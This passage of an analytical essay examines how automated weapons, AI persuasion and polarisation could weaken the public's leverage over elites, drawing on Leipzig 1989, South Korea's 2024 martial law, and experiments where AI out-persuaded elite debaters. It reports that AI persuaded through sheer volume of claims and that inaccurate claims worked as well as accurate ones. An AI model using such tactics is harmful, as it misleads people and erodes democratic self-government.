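Wartime armies had about two million more men after 1859, allowing for lasting differences between countries. They had about 1.2 million fewer after 1970, when cruise missiles became practical. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the "nation in arms", produced no similar jump. Napoleon's largest army was 2.2 times as big as the French army of 1747, but the army of 1918 was more than six times as big as Napoleon's.

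The evidence on railways is strong. The result holds in a wider group of 60 countries and when both world wars are excluded. British figures also support it. Trains helped the army much more than the navy, and between 1813 and 1917 the number of soldiers grew by more than 1,200%, compared with about 150% for sailors. The evidence on missiles is weaker because the result disappears when the world wars are excluded. Great powers have also fought few wars since 1970, and nuclear weapons spread in the same period.

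Smaller armies have not always meant weaker democracies. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both kept holding elections. From the mid-1970s, dozens of countries became democratic while the great powers were reducing their armies. Governments also cut top tax rates in those decades, which is consistent with the idea that conscription had helped to justify high rates. The end of mass armies may therefore have weakened the public's power to tax the rich, even though people kept the vote.

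### Soldiers who cannot refuse

The need for soldiers is central to von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and how AI might undermine them. He finds it more plausible that rulers granted political rights because they needed willing recruits than because they feared revolt, and notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. He doubts that fear of revolt drove democratisation because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's help to overthrow Gaddafi.

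But gun ownership is a poor test of whether rulers feared revolt, because nonviolent campaigns have often won by persuading soldiers to change sides. Aidt and Jensen's finding that reform followed revolutions abroad is more direct evidence that fear mattered. Von Knebel also cites Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden conceded reform to prevent unrest. That account is hard to reconcile with his conclusion.

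If he is right about armies, automation would remove a reason for democracy even in countries where the elite never feared a revolt. He does not expect drones to replace people entirely in the near term, but he thinks they will make governments depend less on citizens willing to fight. An elite might then keep people content with basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, without giving them power.

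Even in a small professional army, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces built to obey would also remove that check.

Even if machines replace soldiers and police, someone still has to order the use of force. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, while several thousand police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready to stop them. Local officials could not get clear instructions from Berlin and pulled their forces back. They would have lacked those instructions even if they had commanded machines. But if they hesitated partly because they doubted their men, reliable machines would have made a massacre easier to order.

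### The revolt example with automated force

In the earlier example, the rich and the poor each received 50 a year, and a revolt would destroy 30 and leave the poor with the remaining 70. Suppose AI raises the rich's share to 90, leaving the poor with 10, and a revolt would still destroy 30. Revolting would then raise the poor's income from 10 to 70, so the rich would have to hand over 60 to remove the motive for revolt in a single year, up from 20.

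The pressure for lasting concessions also grows. Payments in dangerous years can now prevent a revolt only if the chance of a threat in any given later year is at least 63%, up from one in three. In more situations, therefore, the rich can avoid a revolt only by giving the poor the vote or repressing them.

Automated force can reverse this result. Suppose it reduces a revolt's chance of winning the 70 to 7%, and failure leaves the poor with nothing. A revolt would then leave them with about 5 on average, less than the 10 they already have, so they do better not to revolt and the rich need not concede anything.

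The prediction therefore depends on whether AI reduces what the poor have by more than it reduces what they could win. People with less to lose will accept worse odds. Revolt was worthwhile for the poor only above a 71% chance of success when they had 50, but a 15% chance is enough when they have 10. Automated force would have to be very reliable to remove the threat of revolt.

Inequality also gives the rich more reason to fight. With a threat one year in ten, they originally did better to extend the vote once a crackdown's chance of failure passed about 26%. If the vote would cost them 60 a year instead of 20, that point would rise to about 51%. A modest improvement in the reliability of force could then be enough to make repression the better choice. (All these numbers are illustrations.)

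The example applies most directly to people who cannot yet vote. In a democracy, an elite that wanted to stop sharing would have to overturn elections or control their results, and it would need the people who command the machines to cooperate.

### Who controls the machines

Automated weapons still depend on people who can disagree with one another. In 2011 the American air force said it needed at least 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Better automation would reduce that number, and a ruler who needs fewer people can choose them more carefully. If only one person in a hundred would willingly fire on a crowd, a ruler would have to search among five million people to find 50,000 such soldiers, but among only 5,000 to find 50 operators.

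Suppliers can refuse as well. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military, which it said included similar limits. A supplier has much more leverage when no competitor can take its place, but even then it may not care what the public wants.

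Generals and ministers have their own reasons to oppose an army that obeys one man. Insiders have removed most of the autocrats who lost power by force, but they could lose that ability if the ruler no longer needed their troops, which is why Von Knebel expects AI to make coups less likely. The public could benefit if insiders blocked such an army, but they might instead accept it in return for a share of the control.

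Elected governments may keep control of automated forces, as many have kept control of professional armies. But South Korea's experience suggests that this control still depends partly on how soldiers respond to orders. On 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol, the freely elected president, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them avoided using force, and 190 members got inside and voted to end martial law. Yoon gave way within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Automated forces that fully carried out the same orders could have sealed the building before the members arrived.

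Law and engineering could limit which orders military AI obeys. A legislature could require it to refuse orders to attack unarmed civilians or obstruct a parliament, and require a court's approval before anyone used it domestically. Such a system might refuse those orders more reliably than a frightened conscript, because nobody could threaten it with prison.

The hard part is deciding who can change the limits. American nuclear weapons have electronic locks that stop a rogue officer from using them, but the locks do not stop the president. American defence policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons' use of force, but the defence department can rewrite that policy. Whoever controls updates to a weapon's software could remove its restrictions, perhaps secretly. This is another form of the commitment problem, so a restriction would be most convincing if several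 institutions had to approve any change and each could inspect the system.

### Weapons in many hands

If advanced weapons spread beyond governments, people might keep the power to cause damage that Trammell and Patel mention. Von Knebel cites a forecast that groups outside government will be able to obtain fully autonomous weapons within two decades. He thinks elites would still have a reason to appease the public, but warns that the same weapons would reach dangerous people.

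Cheap weapons can already impose large costs. From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used drones and missiles to drive many shipping companies out of the Red Sea. But they governed much of northern Yemen and Iran had helped to arm them, so their success is weak evidence that unorganised citizens could do the same.

The power to destroy is also a poor substitute for a strike or a vote. If a small group could destroy 30 out of a total income of 100, the rich, who receive nine-tenths of it, would lose 27 and might pay nearly that much to prevent the attack. The payment would go to that group, not to the public, and would encourage others to make threats. A government might instead respond with more surveillance and force, as the American government did after the September 2001 attacks, and many frightened citizens would support it.

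### How well AI persuades

An elite that could talk people out of their anger would have less need for force. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. Most of the researchers work at Oxford University or the British government's AI Security Institute.

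In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI system, and measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

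| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement after the coaching was too small to distinguish from chance.

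AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell the difference. A campaign could therefore benefit from AI without telling the truth or having any special understanding of its audience.

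In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence relative to the control group, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign could still hold its conversations in the last week before a vote, or repeat them, though nobody yet knows whether repetition makes the effect last.

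A 13-point shift on a scale of agreement also doesn't mean a gain of 13% of the vote. The participants were paid, while a real campaign would have to persuade busy people to talk politics with a stranger. People may also resist more when a proposal affects their own income, or listen more to a friend than to a chatbot.

Those who control the best AI systems may gain the most from AI persuasion. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that build these systems could decide which positions their systems will argue for. If both sides in a vote on taxing AI companies relied on those companies' systems, equal access would not guarantee a fair contest. But cheap AI persuasion could also help small groups that cannot afford professional campaigners, particularly if it were available from several companies or through free public models.

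### Why an elite might want a divided public

An elite that could shape public opinion with few resources might prefer a divided public. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025), a theoretical paper, models a single elite that needs majority support for whichever of two policies it prefers, but does not know which it will prefer next year. It can move public opinion, but larger moves take disproportionately more resources. If the elite moves opinion at all, it does best to move it towards an even split, because it can then win a majority for either policy by persuading very few people.

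Suppose the cost of shifting public opinion is the square of the number of percentage points it moves. If 80% of people support a policy the elite no longer wants, lowering support by 30 points to an even split costs 900. If 55% support it, lowering support by 5 points costs only 25. An elite that may later change its mind therefore benefits from keeping the public closely divided. AI lowers the cost of each shift, so in the model the elite divides the public faster.

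Competition between elites can reverse this. If two rivals with opposite aims take turns in power, the next ruler can easily win over an evenly split public. The current ruler may therefore prefer a majority too large for the rival to overturn. For example, if getting its way is worth 400 to the rival, the rival would move opinion by at most 20 points at the original cost, so a 70% majority would be safe.

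This protection weakens as persuasion gets cheaper. For illustration, if the cost fell to a quarter of its original level, the rival could afford to shift support by 40 points, and only a majority of at least 90% would be safe. At a ninth, it could shift support by 60 points, and even unanimous support would not be safe. When Kunievsky simulated a long contest between two elites, the even split returned when persuasion was very cheap. Rivalry is therefore most likely to produce agreement while persuasion is still fairly expensive.

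The model helps explain public pressure because a divided public struggles to demand anything together. But in the model, the elite divides people mainly because it is uncertain what it will want. Owners who expect always to oppose a tax on their wealth don't have that uncertainty. They would need only a reliable majority against the tax, or perhaps enough confusion to prevent a majority for it.

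The model also assumes that after an elite shifts public opinion, opinion stays the same until someone pays to change it again. In the persuasion experiments, however, the effects faded, which suggests that an elite would have to keep paying. The public in the model is also passive, with no unions, churches or opposition parties of its own, although these have often helped people resist official persuasion.

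### Whether AI makes organising cheaper

AI could help the public organise as well as help the elite divide it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the participant gave their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

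The increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change people's attitudes, but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. Helping people plan how they would act worked better. These results are encouraging for organisers, since many movements have many sympathisers who do nothing. An AI assistant could remind each of them about a meeting, translate a leaflet or help a tenant find neighbours with the same landlord.

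However, signing a petition demands much less of people than joining a strike or an illegal march. AI can reduce the time it takes to join, but it cannot remove the risk of losing a job or going to prison. It may raise that risk if the police use it to identify organisers, as Chinese police use facial recognition. Easier recruitment also doesn't guarantee a stronger movement, and it may be one reason a smaller share of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s.

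Participation that takes little effort can also lose its value as a warning to the elite. In 2017 the American communications regulator received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of them, mostly supporting repeal, and a college student had submitted more than 7 million opposing it. Officials who know that software can write letters in bulk have good reason to ignore them, though a crowd outside their building is harder to fake.
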